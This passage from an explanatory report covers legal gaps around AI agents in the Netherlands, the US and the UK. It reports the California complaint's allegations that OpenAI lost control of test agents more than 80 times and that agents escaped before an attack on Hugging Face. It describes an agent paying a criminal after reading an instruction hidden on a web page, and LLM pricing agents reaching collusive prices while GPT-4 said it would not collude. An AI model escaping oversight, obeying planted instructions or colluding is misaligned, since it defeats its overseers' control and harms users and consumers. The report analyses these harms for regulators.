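| Choosing the product that failed | AFM, and the Bank of Lithuania as the seller's home supervisor | The seller, if it needed authorisation; the tool's maker, if it gave investment advice or arranged the deal | Discipline authorised firms; fine or stop unauthorised ones | Kifid, the Dutch financial complaints body, for member firms; otherwise the courts |
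| Paying €8,000 | DNB and AFM | Her bank and any firm that provided a payment service | Enforce payment rules | Refund if she did not authorise the payment; Kifid if the bank refuses |
| Signing the broadband contract | ACM | The broadband company | Enforce contract rules and impose fines | 14 days to cancel; afterwards, a disputes committee |
| Sending 40 referral links | ACM | Whoever sent or commissioned the marketing | Order it to stop and impose fines | Contacts can sue if they suffer damage |
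| The service as a whole | ACM for consumer law; AI Office for the AI Act | The tool's maker | Investigate, order changes and impose fines | No individual awards, but a consumer organisation can bring a collective claim |

The ACM covers the subscriber's broadband contract, the unwanted messages and much of consumer law, which Britain divides among Ofcom, the ICO and the CMA. If many people complained about the same tool, the ACM would be more likely than the British regulators to notice the connection, so a fragmentation gap is less likely. But the AFM generally handles Dutch consumer cases about financial services. The two authorities would have to decide whether choosing her investment was a financial service before either could take on her largest loss.

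That loss exposes much the same gap as in Britain. EU investment law requires authorisation to give personal recommendations about financial instruments or pass on a client's orders for them. If the tool did either as a business, the AFM may have a case against its maker. Those rules do not apply if the product was not a financial instrument, and some high-yield products fall outside financial regulation altogether. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets, for instance, does not cover lending them out for interest.

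Whether the bank must refund her depends on the same uncertain question of consent as in Britain, because the UK's payment rules come from the same EU directive. National law mostly determines whether the tool's click bound her to the broadband contract. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg treat the validity of such autonomous actions as one of the main legal challenges agents raise.

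The AI Act adds little for now. Only the AI Office supervises the tool, because the same company made both it and the model. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, and her task would probably fall outside them anyway. A Dutch authority that suspected a breach could refer the case to Brussels, but any fine would go into the EU budget rather than to her.

Her best chance of recovering the €8,000 from the tool's maker may be an ordinary claim for breach of contract. She can sue the American company in the Netherlands if it aimed its service at Dutch consumers. Dutch district courts hear claims of up to €25,000 without requiring a lawyer. She would still have to show that the tool fell short of what the contract promised, and then get the company to pay. If many subscribers had lost money in the same way, a consumer organisation could claim damages for all of them, as Dutch law has allowed since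 2020.

As in Britain, she could also claim compensation under data protection law if the comparison agent had misused her account details to steer the tool towards the failed product. But the Spanish authority would investigate the comparison firm, while the Lithuanian supervisor might hold the records of any commission the seller had paid that firm. A Dutch court might have to decide her claim before either regulator had finished its work.

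## Where are the gaps in the United States?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act or its General Data Protection Regulation. Federal agencies apply older laws to AI agents, and each state adds its own. A state attorney general can often sue a company that a federal agency could also pursue. But Congress wrote exceptions into two laws that someone harmed by an agent might rely on. The FTC Act exempts banks and common carriers, and the law on electronic payments gives little protection to people who have given someone else access to their accounts.

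### How Congress divided the work

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest remit. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so it can investigate the maker of a general-purpose AI tool without first deciding whether the tool gives financial advice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has a similar power that also covers "abusive" practices, but only in consumer finance. It supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with consumer law, and the federal bank regulators do the same for smaller ones.

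If an agent buys an investment, the responsible agency depends on the product's legal classification. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) mainly regulates derivatives, such as futures. Some high-yield products may be neither. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act exempts telecoms carriers, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates. It also exempts airlines, so a flight booked by an agent may fall under the Department of Transportation instead.

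Federal privacy law consists of separate statutes for fields such as health care, finance, credit reports and children's data, and most of them bind particular kinds of organisation. For example, a hospital must protect a patient's diagnosis, but federal health privacy law generally does not protect it in her email inbox, where an agent may read it. The FTC can treat a company's broken privacy promise as deception, but this works best if the promise was clear. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, and California has an agency dedicated to enforcing its law.

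### Firms the FTC cannot reach

Congress exempted banks and common carriers from the FTC Act because other agencies already regulated them. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or a telephone company, that must offer its service to everyone on similar terms. When a telephone company also sells something else, this raises the question of whether the exemption covers that other business too.

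The FTC sued AT&T Mobility in 2014 for slowing down the mobile data of customers who had paid for unlimited plans. AT&T argued that its telephone service made it a common carrier and so exempted the whole company from the FTC's authority. In 2016 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, agreed. A larger panel of the same court reversed that decision in February 2018, holding that the exemption protects a company only to the extent that it provides common carrier services. AT&T later agreed to pay $60 million to settle the case.

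A technology company might have escaped the FTC's authority under AT&T's reading by buying a small telephone company. Under the court's reading, the FTC can hold a telephone company accountable for a shopping agent it offers, but not for its ordinary voice calls.

The boundary still moves when regulators or courts reclassify a service. The FCC made broadband a common carrier service in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and tried to restore the classification in 2024. In January 2025 another federal appeals court ruled that broadband is not a common carrier service, so the FTC can act against broadband companies that deceive their customers.

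The exemption for banks depends on the type of firm, so the FTC cannot act against a bank whose own agent books the wrong hotel, even though booking hotels is not banking. Bank regulators can enforce the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices against banks, which narrows this gap. The bigger difficulty arises when a customer connects a general-purpose tool to her bank account. Banks must manage the risks from their suppliers, but the tool's maker is not a supplier. The FTC can question the maker and a bank regulator can question the bank, but the interaction between their systems may have caused the loss.

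The FTC also has trouble getting people's money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to obtain refunds for consumers. It can still seek them, but often has to win an administrative case before going to court. It also normally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC may therefore be able to stop a misleading agent quickly but take longer to get refunds for its users.

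### Who let the agent into the account?

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978 to protect people who use electronic payments, and the CFPB's Regulation E contains the detailed rules. If a thief takes money from a consumer's account, her loss is limited to $50 if she reports the theft within two days of discovering it, and to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days. Losses after that are uncapped. If she disputes a payment, the bank has to prove that she authorised it.

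These limits apply only to an "unauthorized" transfer. Federal regulations define this as a transfer that another person starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. But the definition excludes a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into an account), unless she has told her bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

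Under an official comment on the rule, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker access to her account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*. Someone who lends her sister a debit card to buy groceries therefore has no right to a refund from the bank if the sister buys a television.

It is not obvious how this applies to an AI agent, since Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A court could see an agent that exceeds its instructions in at least three ways:

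- The agent is like the sister, and the consumer gave it access.
- The agent is software that the consumer used, so she made the payment herself.
- The agent's maker is the other person, and the consumer gave the maker access.

The bank would probably not have to refund her under any of these. That helps explain why *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" against the user. Goodwin sees the real legal uncertainty in disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent.

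Banks are less certain. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade body for retail banks, treats it as an open question whether a consumer who authorises an agent has "provided" an access device. The answer may depend on the technology. A consumer who types her password into a tool has clearly handed over a means of access. She has a better argument that she did not if her bank gave the tool a restricted digital key with a $500 spending limit and the tool spent $8,000.

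The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a payment as unauthorised if a thief makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by fraud. That would seem to cover a criminal who steals an agent's credentials. But if a criminal hides an instruction on a web page, and the agent reads it and pays him with its own valid access, he never obtains the customer's login details. The payment then looks more like one that a customer makes after being tricked by a fraudster, which Regulation E generally does not require a bank to refund.

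The method of payment can also change the result. Under credit card rules, a purchase is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which Goodwin thinks could cover an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can also dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. The ticket meets her stated requirements but is little use to her, and it is unclear whether that makes it unauthorised. If she wins a card dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss, though it may have done nothing wrong.

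A wire transfer is worse for the customer because, under state commercial law, an unauthorised payment generally binds her if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith. The Consumer Bankers Association also worries that agents looking for low fees will choose new payment systems, such as ones that use stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value). These may lack the protections that card networks add voluntarily, so the user could lose the right to a refund.

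Private rules fill some of the gaps. Visa, for example, requires providers of agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. According to Goodwin, following these rules probably protects a provider from the network's penalties but doesn't prevent a user from suing. But the Consumer Bankers Association noted in January that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on agent payments. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents in November 2026.

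### Fewer staff and less supervision

The CFPB, which could resolve much of this uncertainty, has been in upheaval since the start of 2025. That April it tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, but court orders stopped most of the dismissals that year. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. In a memo, the bureau's chief legal officer set out plans to halve the number of examinations, give digital payments a lower priority and leave more enforcement to the states.

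In May 2025, Congress also revoked a CFPB rule that would have let the bureau inspect large payment apps run by nonbanks. The bureau can still sue these companies for breaking the law. But inspectors can find a problem before anyone complains, while a lawsuit usually starts after somebody has noticed the harm. In the same month, the bureau withdrew a proposal to apply the rules on electronic transfers to some payments in digital currencies, including stablecoins.

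Other agencies shrank as well. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency's staff had fallen from 1,315 to 1,221 and would fall to about 1,100. SEC chairman Paul Atkins reported a drop from about 5,000 employees to 4,200 in a year. By the end of 2025, the CFTC had one commissioner instead of the usual five.

The FTC continued to bring AI cases. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, a company that sold conversational AI tools to small businesses, over claims about earnings and refunds. But in December it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because it said the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The two decisions suggest that the agency is willing to punish false promises about AI but is more reluctant to hold a developer responsible for what customers might do with a tool.

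None of these changes created a coverage gap, and a smaller agency could still prioritize AI agents. But the changes make an inaction gap more likely, and they leave people more dependent on the states while the White House is trying to limit what states can do.

### Can Washington override state law?

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can do this by statute, and agencies can sometimes do it under powers Congress has given them, but the president cannot do it by executive order alone.

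President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 tried to put pressure on states over their AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. It sought to make some federal broadband money conditional on a state's AI laws. It also asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI companies, and the FTC to explain when federal law on deception would override state rules that require changes to an AI's truthful output. The order left state laws in force unless a court or Congress set them aside.

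Congress has struggled to agree on preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower draft bill that would displace some state laws for three years. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according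 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In September, Stan (2026) described a stronger proposal in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also override state AI laws. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of other AI bills were before Congress by then. Neither draft had become law when California sued OpenAI in November.

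The case for a single national law is strongest for rules about development. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. State requirements can also conflict with or duplicate one another. For example, New York requires a report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A small company may struggle to follow fifty sets of definitions and deadlines, and the work takes staff time away from making the product safer.

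But removing a state's rule does not give a federal agency the power to enforce a similar one. If Congress displaced California's reporting law without replacing it, there might be no legal duty to report a dangerous incident in that state. Displacing state privacy law would be more serious for ordinary users, because much of their data falls under no general federal law. A national law that imposed the same duties would remove the confusion without creating either gap.

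So the scope of the proposals matters as much as the principle. A ban on laws that target the development of models would probably leave most state consumer protection in place, despite the headline in Tech Times. A shopper could still complain about an agent that deceived her. It is less clear whether a state could still use its ordinary consumer law to challenge how a company builds and tests its models, as California is now doing.

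### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company OpenAI Group and its associated nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled customers and the public about its safeguards.

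California based the suit on two much broader laws rather than on its AI reporting law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state can use it without proving that any particular customer lost money. Public nuisance law lets the state stop interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

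The deception claim looks more conventional than the nuisance claim, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. Nuisance cases against manufacturers have had mixed results. A California appeals court upheld one in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over the marketing of opioids in 2021. OpenAI could also argue that there is no nuisance left to stop, because it has moved its tests to more isolated environments and tightened internet access.

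California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, pay penalties, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian the company misled, the total could be enormous.

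According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state had served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. It alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. California was able to act even though its emergency services office had found no reportable incident, but four months after the attack it was still struggling to find out what had happened.

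OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified. A shared problem might be a reason to bring more cases, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people.

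Private groups have sued a wider range of companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants. Unlike the state, private claimants can use this law only if they have lost money or property as a result of the conduct.

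OpenAI also faces suits from other states, mostly about harm from its chatbot. Florida sued first. On 14 October, eight more states announced separate cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these cases share the same lawyers and long identical passages. States can evidently coordinate without a federal agency to lead them, but eight courts may reach different conclusions about the same product, which is the kind of inconsistency that supporters of preemption complain about.

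### The savings-and-bills case in California

Suppose the subscriber lives in California, has lost $8,000 on the uninsured product, and faces a $240 exit fee. Besides the federal agencies, she could turn to the state's attorney general, privacy agency, and Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), which regulates consumer finance and securities.

| Step | Body | Party it can reach | Power | Redress |
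|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on her income and account details | California's privacy agency; FTC | The tool's maker and the comparison firm, if state privacy law covers them; either firm if it acted deceptively | Order changes; the privacy agency can also impose fines | She can sue under the privacy law only over certain data breaches |
| Choosing the product that failed | SEC; DFPI | The seller; the tool's maker, if it acted as an investment adviser or provided a consumer financial service | Seek penalties and stop the conduct | Either may recover money for customers |
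| Paying $8,000 | CFPB or a bank regulator, depending on the bank's size | Her bank and some payment firms | Enforce payment rules | Refund if the transfer was unauthorised; she can sue if the bank wrongly refuses |
| Signing the broadband contract | FTC; FCC | The broadband company | Act against deception; enforce disclosure rules | Free FCC complaint process, but no general right to cancel |
| Sending 40 referral links | FTC for emails; FCC for texts | Whoever sent the messages or, in some cases, paid for them | Seek or impose penalties | None for emails under federal law; recipients can sue over some texts |
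| The service as a whole | California attorney general | Any of the businesses, with some exceptions | Sue for penalties and court orders | Can seek repayment for customers, but does not represent individuals |

If the failed product was a security, the tool's maker might be an unregistered investment adviser. Federal law defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, and the subscription fee could count as compensation. Publishers of general financial commentary are exempt, but that exemption would be hard to claim because this tool used her income and account details to choose a product for her.

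Winning that argument might not get her savings back. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients who sue under the Investment Advisers Act can cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid for the advice, but not their investment losses. So she could prove that the maker broke the law and receive only her subscription fee. The SEC has wider powers to recover money, but would want evidence that the tool had harmed many people. If the product was not a security, the DFPI might be able to act, because California gave it power in 2020 over many consumer finance companies that need no licence.

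The outcome of her dispute with the bank depends on the rule about access. If the payment was unauthorised and she reported it within two days, she would lose at most $50. If the law treats the tool as someone she let into her account, she would lose the whole $8,000. No ombudsman can settle the dispute for free, although the CFPB forwards complaints to banks and asks them to respond.

She probably has a valid broadband contract. In California, as in many other states, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. Federal rules require broadband companies to show customers a label with the main charges, but they do not settle whether showing it only to an agent is enough, a problem the Consumer Bankers Association points out in disclosure laws generally. She also lacks the 14-day right to cancel that she would have in Britain or the Netherlands, and the federal three-day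 cooling-off rule does not cover ordinary online purchases.

Her contacts have even less protection. A company that rewards people for forwarding its marketing emails can be responsible for those emails under federal law, but only regulators, states and internet providers can enforce that law.

The attorney general is best placed to look at the whole task, as the CMA would be in Britain. If the maker presented the tool as working for its users while taking undisclosed commissions from sellers, that could be deceptive whichever agency regulated the product. Under ordinary agency law, a human agent would need the user's informed consent before acting with such a conflict of interest. But the Consumer Bankers Association notes that the standard legal definition assumes an agent is a person or a business, so a court might not apply that duty to software.

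She could sue the maker in small claims court, where Californians can claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer. The maker's terms may require arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Arbitration clauses often allow small claims but stop customers from suing as a group. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against agent providers.

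She would also be worse off than in Europe if the comparison firm had used her account details to steer the tool towards the failed product. State privacy law would not normally let her claim compensation for that use of her data, and the tool's maker could reply that she had told the tool to share the details. She would instead need to show fraud, negligence or breach of contract, and to get the comparison firm's records through the court.

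## When several firms' agents interact, who can be held responsible?

Even if regulators' remits together covered everything an AI agent can do, nobody could be held responsible for some harms. A regulator acts against a person or firm that broke a rule. But an agent's actions can depend on the developer that trained its model, the company that deployed it, the supplier of a tool it used, the user who instructed it and another company whose agent sent it messages. If each of these parties did its part acceptably, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that harm occurred but no party can be held responsible for it.

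### Failures beyond any one firm's control

A company's control over a task shrinks as its agents deal with more outsiders. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. In the first, one organisation runs all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, such as an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In mid-2026 few companies were deliberately connecting their agents to other companies' agents, so much of the report concerns problems that are likely to grow.

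It identifies four gaps that no company can close by itself. The first is that nobody can issue or cancel identities for every agent on the open internet, so an agent that cheats one company can return under another name. Cancelling a digital credential is hard because there is no reliable way to warn everyone who might check it. Short-lived credentials reduce the problem but work poorly for long-running agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

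A failure that spreads is also hard to stop. A stock exchange can halt trading because it runs the market, but if a corrupted tool in a public directory sends bad instructions to agents at dozens of companies, no operator can halt them all. Reid and colleagues add that an operator who tried might have no legal protection against claims over the interruption.

Companies also tend not to disclose their failures. Public databases mostly record incidents that have already made the news, and miss the subtler failures that companies find internally. One company may therefore treat a failure as a freak accident when several others have already seen it.

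The last gap is that some harms have no decisive contributor, because they result from many actions that were each reasonable. Suppose thousands of shoppers' agents switch to whichever energy supplier is cheapest. The sudden demand leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next one, and prices swing for everybody. Each agent did what its user wanted, and even a perfect record would show only that they caused the problem together. Better logs would help in other cases, where there is a decisive step but investigators cannot identify it because the records are incomplete or the step is hard to spot among thousands.

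### What regulators assume about firms

Most regulation places responsibility on the company that carries out an activity. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a Queen Mary University of London study, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on the company knowing the risks, being able to control them, and being able to explain afterwards what went wrong.

AI supply chains separate knowledge of a model's weaknesses from control over how it is used. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank will use it, and the bank may never learn about those weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep such information confidential. Another company may have adapted the model without fully understanding either the weaknesses or the bank's plans. Some risks appear only when the parts interact, so the companies could not identify them in advance even if they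 shared everything they knew.

Careful monitoring can also work against the company that does it. Reed and colleagues point out that detailed records of an agent's mistakes are evidence against the company that keeps them, possibly under several laws at once. A company that barely monitors its agent can plausibly claim it didn't know about the mistakes.

They examine four regulatory regimes. Most of their proposals apply to more than one regime, so the table shows where each proposal would matter most.

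| Regime | Assumption that agents undermine | Most relevant proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | An organisation can foresee how its systems will use personal data | Technical limits on what an agent can do, as well as a policy for reviewing its decisions |
| UK financial services | Managers can foresee and control their firm's risks | Duties on important suppliers, and automated supervision while systems are running |
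| UK and EU rules for online platforms | Content comes from one user and goes to another | A standard of care that asks whether the AI did at least as well as a human would |
| EU AI Act | Legislators can list the right safety processes in advance | More information from suppliers, and safeguards designed for each use |

The proposal on suppliers has a precedent. The FCA requires financial firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial firms. AI developers may resist similar terms, because they would be making promises about behaviour they cannot predict.

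The proposals for supervision are less convincing. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to identify risks across a whole sector, and suggest requiring the major AI companies to do that analysis. Microsoft, an obvious candidate for that work, funded the research. The idea might still be sensible, but a regulator would need enough expertise to check the results.

### An experiment in price-fixing without a conspiracy

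Collusion between pricing agents is the best-tested example of a harm without an obvious culprit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) made two agents built on GPT-4 compete as sellers, each setting a price in every one of 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices and their own sales and profits, and each could leave notes for itself, but they could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

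The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both produced prices above the competitive level, the price two sellers would charge if each simply made its best response to the other. One set included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other only repeated the profit goal, and it led to substantially higher prices and combined profits close to a monopolist's. With the costs and demand in this experiment, a monopolist would charge about 31% more than two competing sellers, so a small difference in wording could raise customers' prices considerably.

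Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices stayed high. The agents' notes sometimes warned against starting a price war. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which makes undercutting less profitable. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

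Real competitors are rarely as alike as two copies of one model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
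| Two agents with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion looks fragile in markets with many different sellers, but the results are less reassuring for a town with three sellers. Using models of different sizes did not help customers either, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

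Both experiments used simple simulated markets, so their percentages are not forecasts. Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older software. Reid and colleagues cite research finding that margins at German petrol stations rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

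Shoppers' own AI agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on a form of collusion in which an online platform and its sellers, without any agreement, separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents at the shopper's expense.

### Does competition law need an agreement?

Many countries outlaw only explicit agreements to coordinate prices, as *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes. The main US cartel law requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. EU and UK law also cover "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements but still require some contact between the companies. A company can legally watch a competitor's public prices and respond sensibly to them.

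If two shopkeepers had set the same prices in the same way as the two GPT-4 agents, they would probably have broken no cartel law, so holding the agents to a human standard would not help here. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant could be acting in good faith. A cautious merchant might even ask GPT-4 whether it would collude, and GPT-4 answered that it would not.

Competition law is more likely to hold companies responsible if they share more than a market, such as a software supplier. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies software for setting rents, was about landlords sharing information through it. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be liable after a booking platform sent them a message about capping discounts. If an agency knew of the message and did not distance itself, a court could presume that it had agreed to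 the cap. By that reasoning, a company that learns of an arrangement between its agent and a competitor's would be unwise to ignore it. Evidence of such arrangements may not be rare, since Fish and colleagues cite another experiment in which agents that could send messages used them to collude.

In the UK, the CMA can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies if some feature of it harms competition, even if no one has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor found that the major cement producers were coordinating and used this power to order one of them to sell a plant. So Britain has less of a coverage gap for collusion than countries without such a power. But a market investigation takes a long time and changes only future behaviour, so customers who have already overpaid do not get their money back.

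### "The deploying organisation stays responsible"

The DRCF's answer to much of this is that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". A US Justice Department official, whom Fish and colleagues quote, made the same point about pricing software: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Data protection authorities already hold organisations responsible for the results of systems they choose to rely on. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly flagged thousands of people from minorities as suspected benefit fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority applied this principle and rejected the argument.

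The principle also helped a customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as stated on another page of its website, and refused to pay.

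Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its answers were accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Almost everything about the case favoured the customer. One company ran the chatbot, wrote the policy and held the money, and no other company's software had contributed to the mistake. The chatbot only gave information. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the two parts of the website plainly contradicted each other. A cheap local tribunal could hear the claim. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would probably apply to a shop whose own agent promised a refund.

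### Three firms that each behaved reasonably

The regulators' reply is harder to apply when the harm arises from interactions between companies. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her cheaper home insurance without a gap in her cover. The task involves the agent's maker, a comparison service and an insurer. The FCA has authorised all three, so all are within its remit.

The insurer marks her application "accepted". Under the insurer's published terms, this means cover will start once she proves her identity, and the insurer promptly emails her to ask for proof. The comparison service passes on the word "accepted" unchanged. The agent's maker has programmed it to cancel an old policy only after a new insurer has accepted the customer. In all the maker's tests, acceptance meant that cover had begun. The agent cancels her old policy, and that night a pipe bursts and causes £12,000 of damage.

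Each company can give a sensible account of what it did. Holding the deploying organisation responsible does not settle the matter, because all three companies deployed automated systems for customers. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of misunderstanding, in which two organisations' agents attach different meanings to the same word. The DRCF accepts that harm can arise across a network even if each agent appears harmless, and that this makes the harm difficult to attribute.

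She might still get her money back. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and could conclude that one of the companies should have made the condition clearer. A court might agree in hindsight. But neither is certain, and she would have to work out which company to complain about first.

The companies would also have a weaker defence the next time, because once they know that agents can misread "accepted", failing to deal with the problem starts to look careless. But if the three companies settle quietly, the news may not spread, and a different agent and insurer could make the same mistake a month later and still appear to have acted reasonably. Secrecy about incidents slows down repairs and prolongs the period in which nobody is at fault.

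The law does not always require a customer to identify the company most at fault. Under the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful use of personal data, each can be liable for all of the damage. The one that pays can then recover a share from the others. The EU's new product liability rules do not require proof of carelessness, though they exclude purely financial losses. Rules like these leave the argument about blame to the companies, which are better able to have it than the victim is. But the GDPR rule applies only if somebody broke data protection law, and in the insurance example nobody did.

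### A developer, a deployer and a victim in three countries

Clearview AI shows how long a cross-border case can take even when the regulator in the victims' country knows whom to pursue. The American company built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs gathered online, including pictures of people in Britain. Its customers were police and security agencies outside Britain. Reed and colleagues cite it as a case in which regulators refused to treat automated data collection as separate from the company. But that did not settle whether a British regulator could act.

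The ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022. In 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. A higher tribunal decided in October 2025 that the ICO did have jurisdiction. By then, the fine had gone more than three years without a final decision.

An agent can make such a case harder by adding another company. Suppose a Californian developer supplies a model to a company in Singapore, whose agent then loses a British customer's money. A British court may hear her claim, and British law may apply because the loss occurred there. But the agent's logs are in Singapore and the developer's records of testing the model are in California. If she wins, she may need a court in one of those places to enforce the judgment. The British regulator faces a territorial gap that its foreign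 counterparts may not fill, since Californian regulators may see no local victim and regulators in Singapore may see a company that followed its supplier's instructions.

Each country could extend its own rules to foreign developers. Reed and colleagues warn that the developers' home governments may object, and that a developer could have contradictory duties in different countries. They expect less trouble in finance, where regulators already coordinate closely, than in areas such as online content, where countries disagree about what the rules should achieve. Cooperation with the developer's home regulator would be easier, but it depends on that country having similar rules. A large developer could therefore face too many regulators, while a small foreign company that deploys its model might face none.

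## What happened when financial products fell between regulators?

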